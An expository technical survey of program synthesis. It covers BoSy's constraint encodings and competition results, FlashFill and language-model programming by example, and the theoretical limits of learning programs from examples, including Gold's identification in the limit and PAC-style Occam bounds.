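BoSy can write the same constraints in several logics, each with its own solvers. The logics differ mainly in what they can treat symbolically, that is, by using a few variables to stand for all possible values instead of listing each one.

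SAT, the simplest, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a formula true. The SAT encoding has one variable for each combination of machine state, input and next state, and one for each combination of machine state, input and output signal. Each additional input signal doubles the number of possible inputs. An arbiter for eight clients has 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs in each step, so a machine with eight states, one for each client's turn, needs 32,768 of these variables.

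Quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) add the phrases "for all" and "there exists". The constraint system then has the form "there exists an annotation such that, for all inputs, there exist transitions and outputs that satisfy the rules". The annotation comes before "for all inputs" because a pair's number must not depend on the current input. The eight-client arbiter now needs 128 transition and output variables, plus eight for the input signals.

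QBF cannot do the same for machine states, because each constraint involves both the state the machine leaves and the state it enters. If each had its own quantifier, the solver could give the same state different outputs in the two roles. DQBF (dependency quantified Boolean formulas) avoids this by specifying exactly which variables each unknown depends on. EPR, a restricted form of first-order logic, can express the same constraints.

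The fourth option, SMT, combines Boolean logic with other theories such as integer arithmetic. BoSy's SMT encoding resembles the original bounded synthesis encoding and lists inputs and states explicitly.

| Encoding | Inputs | Machine states | Can BoSy extract a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT | listed | listed | no |
| SAT | listed | listed | yes |
| QBF | symbolic | listed | yes |
| DQBF/EPR | symbolic | symbolic | no |

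A further DQBF/EPR version treats the states of the automaton symbolically as well, which gives the most compact constraint system of all.

Extracting the machine is easy with SAT, since the solver's answer directly specifies each transition and output. With QBF it takes two steps. A first solver finds the annotation, which BoSy substitutes into the formula. The resulting formula has the form "for all inputs there exist transitions and outputs" and describes every machine that fits that annotation. A second solver then returns a circuit that computes suitable transitions and outputs from the input.

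### How the encodings performed

The reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, introduced a track for LTL formulas in 2016. Three tools entered, according to the competition's report (Tentrup, Brenguier and colleagues, 2016). BoSy won, ahead of Acacia, which solves games, and Party, which uses bounded synthesis with an SMT solver.

The BoSy paper compares the encodings on 195 specifications from that competition, allowing an hour to decide whether each one is realizable. The QBF encoding solved the most, followed by SAT and then SMT. The DQBF encodings were not competitive, which Faymonville and colleagues attribute to the limited choice of DQBF solvers. A more compact constraint system thus helped only until the solvers could no longer take advantage of it.

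The companion paper on encodings used almost the same benchmarks, 201 specifications in all, and a memory limit of 8 gigabytes. For families of specifications that increase in size, Faymonville and colleagues recorded the largest size each method solved and its total time in seconds up to that point. The DQBF column shows results for the version with symbolic machine states, because the version that also treats automaton states symbolically solved none of these families.

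| Family | SAT | QBF | DQBF | Acacia | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arbiter | 7 (1,009 s) | 8 (3 s) | 3 (101 s) | 8 (59 s) | 6 (903 s) |
| Full arbiter | 4 (2,995 s) | 3 (0.6 s) | 2 (13 s) | 5 (2,683 s) | 3 (112 s) |
| Load balancer | 5 (1,149 s) | 8 (83 s) | 2 (75 s) | 5 (271 s) | none |
| Generalized buffer | 2 (2,094 s) | 2 (3,543 s) | none | 6 (3,195 s) | 2 (793 s) |

QBF did best over the whole benchmark set, but not on every benchmark. On the full arbiter, it was fast up to size 3 but failed at size 4, which SAT solved. Acacia was well ahead on the buffer.

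After every tool's output went through the same minimisation step, the circuits from BoSy's QBF encoding were much smaller than Acacia's and somewhat smaller than Party's. Acacia's strategies may depend on the current state of the specification automaton, so the machine has to track that state, which may be unnecessary.

The BoSy paper also tests the parts of the pipeline on a load balancer with five clients. Spot translated the formula into an automaton with a third as many states as the one from ltl3ba. With Spot's automaton, the constraint system was smaller and BoSy ran faster, especially with SAT. On this and other benchmarks, the QBF encoding usually led to smaller circuits, but extracting a machine took less computation with SAT.

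Bounded synthesis minimises the number of states, but a machine with few states can still need a complicated circuit or be hard to read. In *Bounded Synthesis of Reactive Programs*, Gerstacker, Klein and Finkbeiner criticise synthesis tools for flattening everything into a huge state graph without loops or operations on variables. They apply bounded synthesis to a small programming language with "if" and "while", limiting the size of the program. In their preliminary experiments, encoding the program's syntax directly in the constraints worked better than simulating the program with an automaton.

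### What has to be trusted

The annotation argument is sound, but a BoSy result also depends on software from several teams. The translator must produce an automaton that matches the formula. BoSy must write the constraints and read the solution correctly. Any preprocessing of the constraints must be correct, and the solver's answer must satisfy them. ABC, which shrinks the circuit, must preserve its behaviour.

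If the translator lost the "client 2 waiting" state, the constraints would be satisfiable at n = 1, and even a correct solver could return a machine that serves only client 1. A solver that wrongly reported "unsatisfiable" would do less damage. BoSy would raise n and might return a larger machine than necessary or run out of time, but this error alone could not make it return a wrong machine.

BoSy can export its machines as circuits or in the input language of NuSMV, a model checker, so the user can check them against the original formula. This check catches a wrong machine whichever part of the pipeline caused the error, unless the model checker shares the fault, for example by using the same translator. It does not test whether a smaller correct machine exists.

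Such errors do occur. In 2019 the SYNTCOMP organisers installed ltlsynt, Spot's synthesis tool, and found a bug caused by an incorrect optimisation. SemML's developers wrote their own model checker to validate the machines and circuits that SemML produces.

### The competition since BoSy

In 2018, tools that follow the classical method took the lead. Strix won the LTL tracks every year from its release until it stopped competing in 2023, and SemML won the realizability track in 2024. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that in SYNTCOMP 2025, ltlsynt solved 1,297 of 1,586 specifications and SemML solved 1,295, with 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory for each. A language model working in a loop with a model checker has since solved more of these specifications than either tool.

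We can learn little about the methods of ltlsynt and SemML from ltlsynt's win over SemML in 2025. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026), which presents improvements to ltlsynt, attributes the win to a technical defect in SemML. In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) explain that new benchmarks had triggered a crash that was trivial to fix, and that nobody had updated ltlsynt since 2024. Both tools reduce synthesis to a parity game, as Spot's documentation confirms for ltlsynt.

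SemML 2.0, from April 2026, performed best in its developers' own comparison of four tools on 1,585 specifications from SYNTCOMP 2025, with 30 minutes for each. The three tasks were deciding realizability, producing a Mealy machine and producing a circuit.

| Tool | Realizability decided | Mealy machine | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
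| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

The gaps look modest partly because only a few hundred specifications can separate the tools, since every tool solved 924 in under ten seconds and none solved 128. On specifications that took at least one tool more than 30 seconds, SemML 2.0 produced circuits on average about 2.6 times as fast as Strix and 3.9 times as fast as ltlsynt. The SYNT (2026) workshop programme lists a presentation of the SYNTCOMP 2026 results for 25 July but gives no figures.

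SemML 2.0 also uses a search much like BoSy's, but only after solving the game. Solving the game gives it a set of winning strategies, since several replies may be equally good at the same position. It then tries to merge states whose behaviour is compatible. It encodes the conditions for a fixed number of merged states as a SAT problem and looks for the smallest number that works.

This search starts from strategies that already satisfy the formula, so the solver only has to make the machine smaller. But it covers only the strategies that came out of the game, so it misses any smaller machine that follows a different strategy. When the machine is too large for the SAT solver, SemML switches to a faster but cruder reduction. Using only the cruder methods, it produced 1,392 circuits instead of 1,375, but the average quality score dropped from 1.82 to 1.59. The score has a maximum of 2 and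 falls by one point for every tenfold increase in size.

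## Building a program from input-output examples

Inductive synthesis, like BoSy, searches a set of candidates, called the program space. It keeps every program that reproduces a finite list of examples, whereas BoSy keeps a machine only if it satisfies a formula on every input sequence. Many programs usually reproduce the examples, so the synthesiser also needs a way to choose among them.

For *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011), Gulwani studied Excel help forums and found that people mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. One user needed to extract phone numbers from lines of messy text. An expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]" and failed on a line with no bracket. The second located the number by the first hyphen and failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third looked for the pattern ???-???-????,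 where each question mark stands for any character, and worked on all the user's lines. Exchanges like this could take days. Gulwani's synthesiser, FlashFill, does the expert's job in a fraction of a second. It was released to the public in Excel 2013, and Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe it as a first mass-market product.

### A language small enough to search

Suppose a spreadsheet has a column of full names, and the user wants an initial and a surname instead. The user types one example:

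Ada Lovelace → A. Lovelace

FlashFill searches for programs in a small language that Gulwani designed for such tasks. Each program joins pieces of text, which are either constants, such as ". ", or substrings of the input. The program defines a substring by its start and end positions. A position can be a fixed number of characters from either end of the text, or a place described by its surroundings, such as "just before the last run of letters". Loops let a program turn "International Business Machines" into "IBM", and conditions let it add a default area code only to phone numbers that lack one.

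FlashFill's language omits "either this or that" patterns and most forms of repetition, because with them FlashFill could not efficiently list every pattern that matches a piece of text. This restriction also excludes some tasks, such as converting a date into a day of the week. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, point out that a restricted language effectively hard-codes an engineer's knowledge of which programs are promising.

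### Merging programs that agree on the examples

The simplest search lists programs from shortest to longest, runs each on the examples and discards those that give a wrong output. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, so practical enumerators merge programs that give the same outputs on all the examples.

Suppose the user adds a second example, Alan Turing → A. Turing. The expressions "first character", "first capital letter" and the constant "A" all produce "A" for both names. An enumerator needs to keep only one of them, because replacing one with another inside a longer program can't change its output on the examples. If there are three ways to produce the initial and four to produce the surname, keeping one of each reduces twelve combinations to one.

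The merge is valid only for the current examples. If the enumerator has kept the constant "A" and the user then adds Grace Hopper → G. Hopper, "first character" produces "G" but the constant still produces "A". The enumerator has to separate them again, and the simplest way is to restart the search with all three examples.

Gulwani calls programs observationally equivalent if they give the same results on the user's inputs. In the phone-number case, a pattern that accepts only digits gives the same results on the user's lines as one that accepts any character, so there is no need to choose between them for that spreadsheet.

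### Version spaces

FlashFill stores the version space, the set of all programs in its language that fit the examples so far, rather than just one representative. The set can be huge, but its programs share most of their parts.

The output "A. Lovelace" has 11 characters. FlashFill builds a graph with 12 nodes, one for each position before, between and after the characters, and 66 edges, one from each node to every later node. Each edge stands for one piece of the output and is labeled with every way to produce that piece, either as a constant or with a substring expression that extracts it from "Ada Lovelace". A path from the first node to the last is a way of assembling the whole output. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such paths, and far more programs, because each edge on a path can have many expressions. To keep the labels compact, FlashFill stores the possible start and end positions of a substring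 as separate lists, so 20 starts and 20 ends represent 400 expressions.

This works because each operation in the language can run backwards. FlashFill can find every place where a piece of output occurs in the input without generating and testing programs.

The second example gives another graph, with 45 edges for the nine characters of "A. Turing". FlashFill then intersects the two graphs by pairing edges from the first with edges from the second and keeping only the expressions that appear in both labels. The edges for "Lovelace" and "Turing" have different constants, so FlashFill drops both constants. It also drops "from the fifth character onwards", because "Turing" starts at the sixth character of its input. It keeps "the last word", which is in both labels. But it also keeps the constant "A. ", because the edges for that text have the same constant in both graphs.

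| Program | Ada Lovelace | Alan Turing | Grace Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant "A. Lovelace" | A. Lovelace | A. Lovelace | A. Lovelace |
| constant "A. ", then last word | A. Lovelace | A. Turing | A. Hopper |
| first character, ". ", then last word | A. Lovelace | A. Turing | G. Hopper |
| first character, ". ", then second word | A. Lovelace | A. Turing | G. Hopper |

The second example removes the program in the first row but not the one in the second, which prints "A. " before every surname. Grace Hopper → G. Hopper removes that program too. The user could have skipped Alan Turing, who has the same initial as Ada Lovelace, and removed both programs with the Grace Hopper example alone.

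Sometimes no single way of joining pieces fits all the examples. FlashFill then sorts the examples into as few groups as it can, each with its own program, and looks for a condition on the input that separates the groups. If it can't find one, an example alone in its group may contain a typing error. In one test, a user had typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones, while the other rows copied the first name exactly. FlashFill flagged that row and suggested "Kimberly, J."

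Gulwani proves that every program the algorithm returns reproduces all the examples. He only conjectures that the algorithm finds a program whenever the language contains one that fits them, though he found no counterexample in practice.

### Ranking the survivors

FlashFill ranks programs by simplicity, placing those that join fewer pieces higher. It also ranks copying text from the input above printing a constant, positions described by the surrounding text above fixed character counts, and broad classes of characters above narrow ones. Gulwani admits that some of these choices are subjective, but reports that they work well.

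Preferring the program with fewer pieces gives the wrong answer for the names. The program that prints the constant "A. " and the one that copies the first character both fit the first two examples, but the first joins two pieces and the second joins three. By that rule alone, Grace Hopper would become "A. Hopper".

FlashFill guards against this by running every program in the version space on each row, not just the top-ranked one. It fills in the top-ranked output and highlights the cell if any of the programs disagree. Here the remaining programs produce both "A. Hopper" and "G. Hopper", so the user sees a highlighted cell and can pick the right answer from a list. The algorithm then learns again from three examples.

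Gulwani tested the prototype on more than 100 problems, and it solved each in less than 0.1 seconds on average. One round was typically enough if the user began with an example of each format in the data. No problem took more than four rounds or ten examples.

FlashFill can fill a column correctly using a program that would fail on other inputs. Ben Zorn wanted to count visits only to pages in a "pictures" folder, and gave examples in which other pages got a 0. FlashFill's language could not search for the word "pictures", so it found a program that checked whether the address contained six slashes, which was true of exactly the picture pages in that spreadsheet. The program would have ignored visits to a page directly inside the folder, because its address would have had five slashes.

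### Language models as priors

Hand-written ranking rules favour some programs over others before seeing how they behave on new inputs. Later researchers learned the ranking from data. More generally, a synthesiser can use a prior, a weighting over programs, to choose among those consistent with the examples. A language model trained on code provides a prior over a general-purpose language such as Python, because it assigns a probability to every program text, so the synthesiser no longer needs a small language designed for one kind of task.

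Li and Ellis found in 2024 that language models were poor at programming by example without further training, and fine-tuned an open model, DeepSeekCoder, for the task. Starting from a small set of hand-made problems, they had a language model write many new programs and inputs, and ran each program to get the correct outputs. They then trained DeepSeekCoder to recover the program from the inputs and outputs.

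For each problem, the model writes tens or hundreds of programs. The system discards those that contradict an example and picks one of the rest at random. On a hard set of text-editing problems, the largest fine-tuned model solved 82%, against 33% for FlashFill. It also solved problems outside FlashFill's language, such as turning state abbreviations into full names, which requires knowledge that isn't in the examples. On 88% of the problems, at least one sampled program was correct. The six-point gap comes from problems where the system picked a wrong program that also fit the examples.

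The fine-tuned models' accuracy depended on their training problems. A smaller version scored 76% after training on problems similar to the test, but 59% after training on an easier set. FlashFill's search over a restricted language does not rely on new tasks resembling old ones.

Examples also help models that already have a description in words. *DatalogBench* (September 2026) tests models on translating questions into Datalog, a logic-based query language. Adding one input-output example raised the average accuracy of six models by 5.7 to 6.9 points, depending on how the prompt described the data. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 75.7%. Symbolic synthesisers that learn from examples reached at most 36.0%, even under rules that favoured them.

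### How often ten examples were enough

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,114 hidden Python functions. For each function, the model starts with ten input-output examples and may run the function on inputs it chooses, up to 30 examples in total. It may also submit a program to a differential tester up to twice. The tester runs the program and the hidden function on many inputs and looks for one where their outputs differ. If it finds one, the model receives it as a new example.

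OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of 18 models in early 2025, solved 52.7% of the problems. It solved 59.5% when the prompt included the function's real name, such as "is_palindrome", along with the same examples.

Wei and colleagues also tested the first program o3-mini wrote for each problem, counting the versions with and without names separately. Of 2,228 first programs, 1,506 reproduced all ten examples, but only 866 passed the tester. The other 640, about 42% of those that fitted every example, were wrong on other inputs. Stronger models have appeared since, so this percentage describes o3-mini rather than current systems.

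In CodeARC, a program must match the hidden function even where that function's behaviour is accidental. One hidden function checked whether the items in a list were all different. It used a Python set, so it crashed on certain kinds of item. The model's first program compared the items pair by pair, which seems reasonable, but the tester found an input that made the hidden function crash. The model then switched to a set so that its program crashed too.

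*Schema* (2026) uses the same cycle in an agent that explores an unknown environment. The agent writes a program to predict what happens next, tests each revision on the steps it has recorded, and uses failed predictions as new evidence.

### Choosing the next example

In CodeARC the model decides for itself which inputs to try and when to stop. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, replace both decisions with a calculation:

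1. A language model sees the examples and writes 64 programs. The algorithm discards those that contradict an example. Each of the others counts equally at first, so a behaviour that the model produces often gets more weight.
2. The algorithm runs the programs on 64 inputs, which a language model has generated in advance, and groups programs that agree on all of them. A group's weight is the total weight of its programs, as a share of the whole.
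3. For each of the 64 inputs, the algorithm works out how the groups divide over the possible answers. It picks the input whose answer should be most informative and asks the user, or the hidden function, for the correct output.
4. The algorithm discards the programs that gave a different answer and rescales the weights. If too few programs remain, the language model writes new ones from the longer list of examples, and the algorithm adjusts their weights so that the original prior still applies.
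5. The algorithm stops as soon as one group holds more than half the weight, and returns a program from that group.

The measure in step 3 is expected information gain. Because every program in a group gives the same answer, it equals the entropy of the predicted answer, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the total weight of the groups whose answer is y. An input scores 0 bits if all the groups give the same answer, and 1 bit if it splits them into two halves of equal weight.

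Suppose three groups remain after the examples for Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing, with weights chosen here for illustration:

| Next input | Constant "A. ", last word (0.30) | First character, last word (0.45) | First character, second word (0.25) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Kay | A. Kay | A. Kay | A. Kay | 0 bits |
| Grace Hopper | A. Hopper | G. Hopper | G. Hopper | 0.88 bits |
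| Grace Brewster Hopper | A. Hopper | G. Hopper | G. Brewster | 1.54 bits |

The algorithm selects Grace Brewster Hopper as the next input because each group gives a different output for that name. If the user answers "G. Hopper", only the middle group remains and the search ends. If none of the 64 inputs had included a middle name, the algorithm would have selected Grace Hopper instead. The same answer would then have raised the middle group's share to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. Because that is more than half, the algorithm would have stopped without determining how to handle middle names.

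Chan and Cotterell prove an upper bound on the number of questions needed. If every answer is guaranteed to provide at least one bit of information, each question at least doubles the correct group's share of the weight. A correct group that starts with a thousandth of the weight therefore passes one half within nine questions. But the algorithm returns a wrong group exactly when some group that started with more weight than the correct one agrees with every answer. The paper also bounds how often a program from the correct group errs on new inputs.

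They tested the algorithm on CodeARC with six open models, all much smaller than the strongest current ones. They compared it with the original CodeARC agent, which chooses its own inputs and, unlike the algorithm, may consult the tester twice.

| Model | Accuracy from 1 starting example, agent → algorithm | Accuracy from 10, agent → algorithm | Examples used, starting from 1, agent → algorithm |
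|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% → 16.6% | 12.5% → 17.6% | 19.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% → 21.2% | 14.2% → 27.3% | 16.6 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% → 22.9% | 15.6% → 32.2% | 19.5 → 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% → 33.4% | 29.9% → 41.5% | 11.1 → 10.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% → 24.0% | 11.3% → 33.2% | 13.3 → 5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% → 17.0% | 26.4% → 22.6% | 16.2 → 13.5 |

Olmo3-7B gained the most accuracy, 22 points, when it started with ten examples. Qwen2.5-7B saved the most examples, 10.5, when it started with one example. Ministral-8B became less accurate.

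The choice of question had little effect on accuracy. When the algorithm picked inputs at random from the same 64, accuracy stayed within a few points for every model, though each run used about one more example. Every model was less accurate when the algorithm asked no questions and returned a program from the heaviest group.

Most failures came from the language models. In 13% to 49% of runs that began with one example, depending on the model, no sampled program fitted the answers by the end. In another 34% to 63%, the algorithm returned a wrong program. The prior was miscalibrated because the heaviest group was correct far less often than its share of the weight suggested, so a wrong group could exceed half the total weight after one or two questions. Runs that returned a program used fewer than three examples on average, though 30 were allowed.

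Accuracy rose with the number of programs sampled and had not levelled off at 256, the largest number tested. Chan and Cotterell note that CodeARC's hidden functions may not be the ones people would find plausible, so the prior might be better calibrated for what users want.

### Where examples suit the task

Chan and Cotterell's intended users include linguists who can divide a sentence of their native language into units but can't program a tokenizer, the tool that does it automatically. Such a person can answer each of the algorithm's questions at a glance. The algorithm uses more computing time to save the person effort. In Chan and Cotterell's tests, it made 32 to 78 calls to the language model per problem, compared with 5 to 10 for the CodeARC agent.

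Spreadsheets are also a good fit because the inputs are finite and the user can see them all. FlashFill only has to narrow the candidates until the remaining programs agree on the rows in the sheet, even if they may differ on other names. Highlighting the doubtful cells spares the user from reading thousands of rows to find them.

But FlashFill highlights a cell only when the remaining programs produce different outputs for it. Suppose the column contains Yao Ming, whose family name comes first, and the user wants "M. Yao". Both programs in the table above that remain after the Grace Hopper example print "Y. Ming". If the other remaining programs do too, FlashFill leaves the cell unmarked, and the user will find the mistake only by reading that row.

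## Why examples alone cannot guarantee correctness

FlashFill's mistake on Yao Ming's name illustrates a limit on every method that learns from examples. Take any finite list of examples, any program P that fits them, and any input x₀ that is not on the list. The following program fits the examples too:

If the input is x₀, return something other than P(x₀). Otherwise, return P's output.

Suppose a program P passes every example, and x₀ is an input the examples don't include. We can alter P to return a different output on x₀ using only a comparison and a conditional, which every general-purpose programming language has. The altered program still passes every example. The two programs differ on x₀, so at least one of them is wrong there, but running the examples cannot show which. If P is correct everywhere, the altered program is the wrong one. Adding x₀ to the examples would exclude it,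 but the same change can be made for any other input still missing.

Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction is a version of this argument in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains it with emeralds. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every green emerald examined before t is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds not examined before t.

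A sensible programmer would prefer P because the altered program looks contrived, but that preference comes from experience of programs, not from the examples, and it is sometimes wrong. The rule "every fourth year is a leap year" is right for all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 2100. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the correct program needs an odd-looking exception.

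### Counting the programs that remain

A function with four on-off inputs and one on-off output has 2⁴ = 16 possible input combinations. Each combination can produce either output, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. Ten distinct examples fix ten of the 16 outputs and leave six free, so 2⁶ = 64 different functions fit all ten examples.

For each unseen combination, 32 of the 64 functions output "on" and 32 output "off". If all functions are equally likely, the ten examples therefore give no evidence about the other six combinations. Only one of the 64 functions is right on all six, and 20 are wrong on exactly three.

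Restricting the programming language reduces the number of candidate programs, but the number can still be enormous. *SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) used a language similar to FlashFill's and counted the programs that fitted examples of a text-editing task, which was to find the first four words of a text and put commas between them. About 10⁴² programs fitted the first example, about 10²⁰ fitted two, 304,128 fitted four, and 18 fitted twelve. After two examples, the synthesiser chose a program that copied the first two characters of the text instead of the first word, because in both examples the first separator came after two characters. After nine examples, it was still returning programs that were too specific.

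### Learning without knowing when to stop

In 1967 E. Mark Gold, who was interested in how people and machines learn languages, studied what a learner can achieve if the examples never stop arriving. The examples can come in any order, but every possible example must eventually appear. At each step, the learner receives an example and names a hypothesis, which it may change later. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some step onwards, it always names the same correct hypothesis. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the research that followed.

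A simple learner can do this for programs. It works through a numbered list of candidates that includes a correct one, and always outputs the first candidate that fits all the examples so far. If the first correct program is number 1,000, each of the 999 before it is wrong on some input. That input eventually appears among the examples, and the learner rules the program out for good. After at most 999 changes, it reaches number 1,000 and stays there.

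However, the learner has no way to detect when its hypothesis is correct. A hypothesis that has survived a million examples may be right, or the next example may refute it. If the learner stops after n examples, the list may also contain a program that fits those n examples but differs on a later one. Had that program been the target, the learner would have seen the same n examples and stopped with the same answer, which would have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James on the same problem in science, where "no bell tolls" when someone finds the right answer. Waiting for certainty doesn't help, because the learner would then never name a program.

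Identification in the limit therefore offers no assurance about the program a user has today. It also requires the learner to run the candidates, so every program on the list must halt on every input, and no algorithm can produce a list of such programs that covers every function they can compute. Gold showed that a learner who sees only strings in a language, and never strings labelled as outside it, cannot learn even the class of regular languages, which are the ones a finite-state machine can recognise. Strings in the language can never contradict a hypothesis that accepts too much. Similarly, a developer who tests an email-address checker only on valid addresses will never discover that it accepts everything.

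### A bound on the error

Learning theorists have obtained a more useful result by accepting a weaker guarantee. Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 that a learner should be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, except with a small probability δ, its hypothesis is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data is a PAC learner.

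Chan and Cotterell use a version of their result for programs. Let p(f) be the prior weight of program f, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Draw N inputs at random and label each with the correct output. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that fits all N examples satisfies

error(f) ≤ (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N,

where error(f) is the probability that f is wrong on a new input drawn in the same way.

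A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−εN). But a synthesiser chooses among many programs, and some bad ones may fit by luck. The proof therefore gives each program f an allowance of δ × p(f) for fitting by luck. A program whose error is above the bound fits all N examples with probability less than its allowance. The allowances add up to at most δ, so the probability that any such program fits is also at most δ.

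Suppose a program has a prior weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, and a user wants 99% confidence that it is wrong on at most one input in a thousand. Then ln(2⁵⁰) is about 34.66 and ln(100) is about 4.61, so the user needs 39.26 / 0.001, or about 39,300 examples. Other requirements change the number as follows:

| Prior weight | Largest error allowed | Confidence | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 1% | 99% | 3,930 |
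| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 0.1% | 99% | 39,300 |
| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 0.1% | 99.9999% | 48,500 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.1% | 99% | 73,900 |
| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 0.0001% | 99% | 39.3 million |

Raising confidence takes few additional examples, but each tenfold reduction in the error bound takes ten times as many. No finite number of examples reduces the bound to zero.

Of the 39,300 examples, about 4,600 would be enough for a program chosen before any were drawn. The other 34,700 account for choosing the program after seeing the examples. Even for a program chosen beforehand, a much smaller number of tests is weak evidence of correctness. A program that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs passes 100 random tests with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and passes 1,000 about 37% of the time.

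A weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ is high for a program of ordinary size. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound in which a program's weight depends only on its length. For a 200-character program written in an alphabet of 128 characters, that version requires about 986,000 examples to reach the same error and confidence.

In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi disputes the common reading of such bounds as a mathematical argument for preferring simple explanations. The proof above does not use program length. If someone listed a thousand very long programs in advance and gave each a weight of 1/1,000, those programs would get a tighter bound than a short program with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. Short programs do well because there are few of them, so each can have a fairly large weight.

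### Reducing the number of examples

Wang and colleagues turned the bound into a stopping rule for synthesisers. Their tool, SynGuar, collects examples one at a time and counts the programs that still fit. It then treats those programs as equally likely and calculates how many fresh examples the bound requires. In the comma task, 18 programs remained after 12 examples. For an error of at most 5% with 98% confidence, SynGuar needed (ln 18 + ln 50) / 0.05, or 137 more examples, for a total of 149. If it had used the 10⁴² programs that remained after one example, it would have needed 2,018.

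They compared synthesisers with and without this rule on two sets of text tasks. Those without it received either four random examples or the two to ten supplied with the task.

| Tasks | Correct without the rule | Correct with the rule | Average examples with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 197 |
| SyGuS 2019 competition | 36 of 59 | 53 of 59 | 357 |

Unlike FlashFill's ranking, the stopping rule does not depend on assumptions about what users want, but few spreadsheet users would type 197 examples to use it.

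Choosing the inputs carefully saves more of the user's effort. By Chan and Cotterell's doubling argument, a target with a prior weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ needs at most 50 one-bit questions, unless the algorithm stops on a wrong group first. The algorithm still needs a large random sample of inputs to compare the candidates, but the user has to supply outputs for at most 50 of them. With the 64 inputs used in their experiments, the error bound for such a program is 61%, which is too weak to guarantee correctness. For a bound of 10% with 99% confidence, the program would need about a sixth of the total weight. When Chan and Cotterell varied the sample from 2 to 256 inputs, larger samples made runs less likely to settle on the correct group, but the runs that did were more likely to return a correct program.

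### What the bound assumes

The weights must not depend on the examples used in the bound. Otherwise, one could look at the examples, pick any program that fits them and give it a weight of 1. SynGuar avoids this by drawing its second batch of examples only after it has fixed the weights. A language model whose training data included the examples violates this requirement, and the violation is hard to detect.

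The condition also explains why memorising examples gives no useful guarantee. A program that stores N on-off answers in a table needs at least N bits, so a prior based on length gives it a weight of at most 2⁻ᴺ. The bound on its error is then at least ln 2, or 69%, however large N is. For example, Singhal and colleagues trained BLOOM-75M, a small language model, on 100,000 examples of a function that depends on ten of 100 input bits. The model fitted every example but was right on only 50.7% of new inputs, about the same as guessing. A short program that fitted the same examples would have been guaranteed more than 99% accuracy.

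*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a paper in the philosophy of science, adds that the examples must be error-free, independent, and all drawn from the same distribution. For the result to matter to a user, the program's inputs in use must also come from that distribution.

Random tests can miss rare failures even when the tests come from the same distribution as real inputs. A program that fails on one input in a million has a 96% chance of passing 39,300 random tests. If it then handles a million requests a day, it will fail about once a day. The bound that random testing gives on the failure rate is also an average over inputs, so it does not give more weight to the failures that do the most harm.

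An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose a login function takes a 64-bit code and wrongly accepts one particular code for every account. Its error rate on random codes is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, far below any bound that testing could establish, but anyone who knows the code can get in every time. Similarly, ordinary use did not expose the Shellshock flaw in Bash, but a deliberately constructed input did.

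Even without an attacker, the inputs used for testing can be distributed differently from those the program receives in use. Chan and Cotterell draw their inputs from a language model that has seen the starting examples, and they state that the bound guarantees nothing beyond that distribution. The differential tester used to judge the final programs may find a counterexample that the language model would rarely produce.

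### When examples are enough

A finite list of examples can guarantee correctness if it includes every input. For the function with four on-off inputs, 16 examples leave only one possible function. A single 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion values, so testing them all takes a little over an hour at a million tests per second. Testing every pair of such integers would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second. Exhaustive testing also requires knowing the correct output for every input and knowing that nothing else, such as the time of day or an earlier call, affects the result.

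Synthesis is easier when the program only has to be correct on a finite set of inputs. A search that runs candidate programs in parallel will eventually find one that works on those inputs, if one exists. *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete* (2024) shows that when the program must be correct on all inputs, no algorithm can reject every unsolvable synthesis problem in finitely many steps, even if it can consult a perfect verifier.

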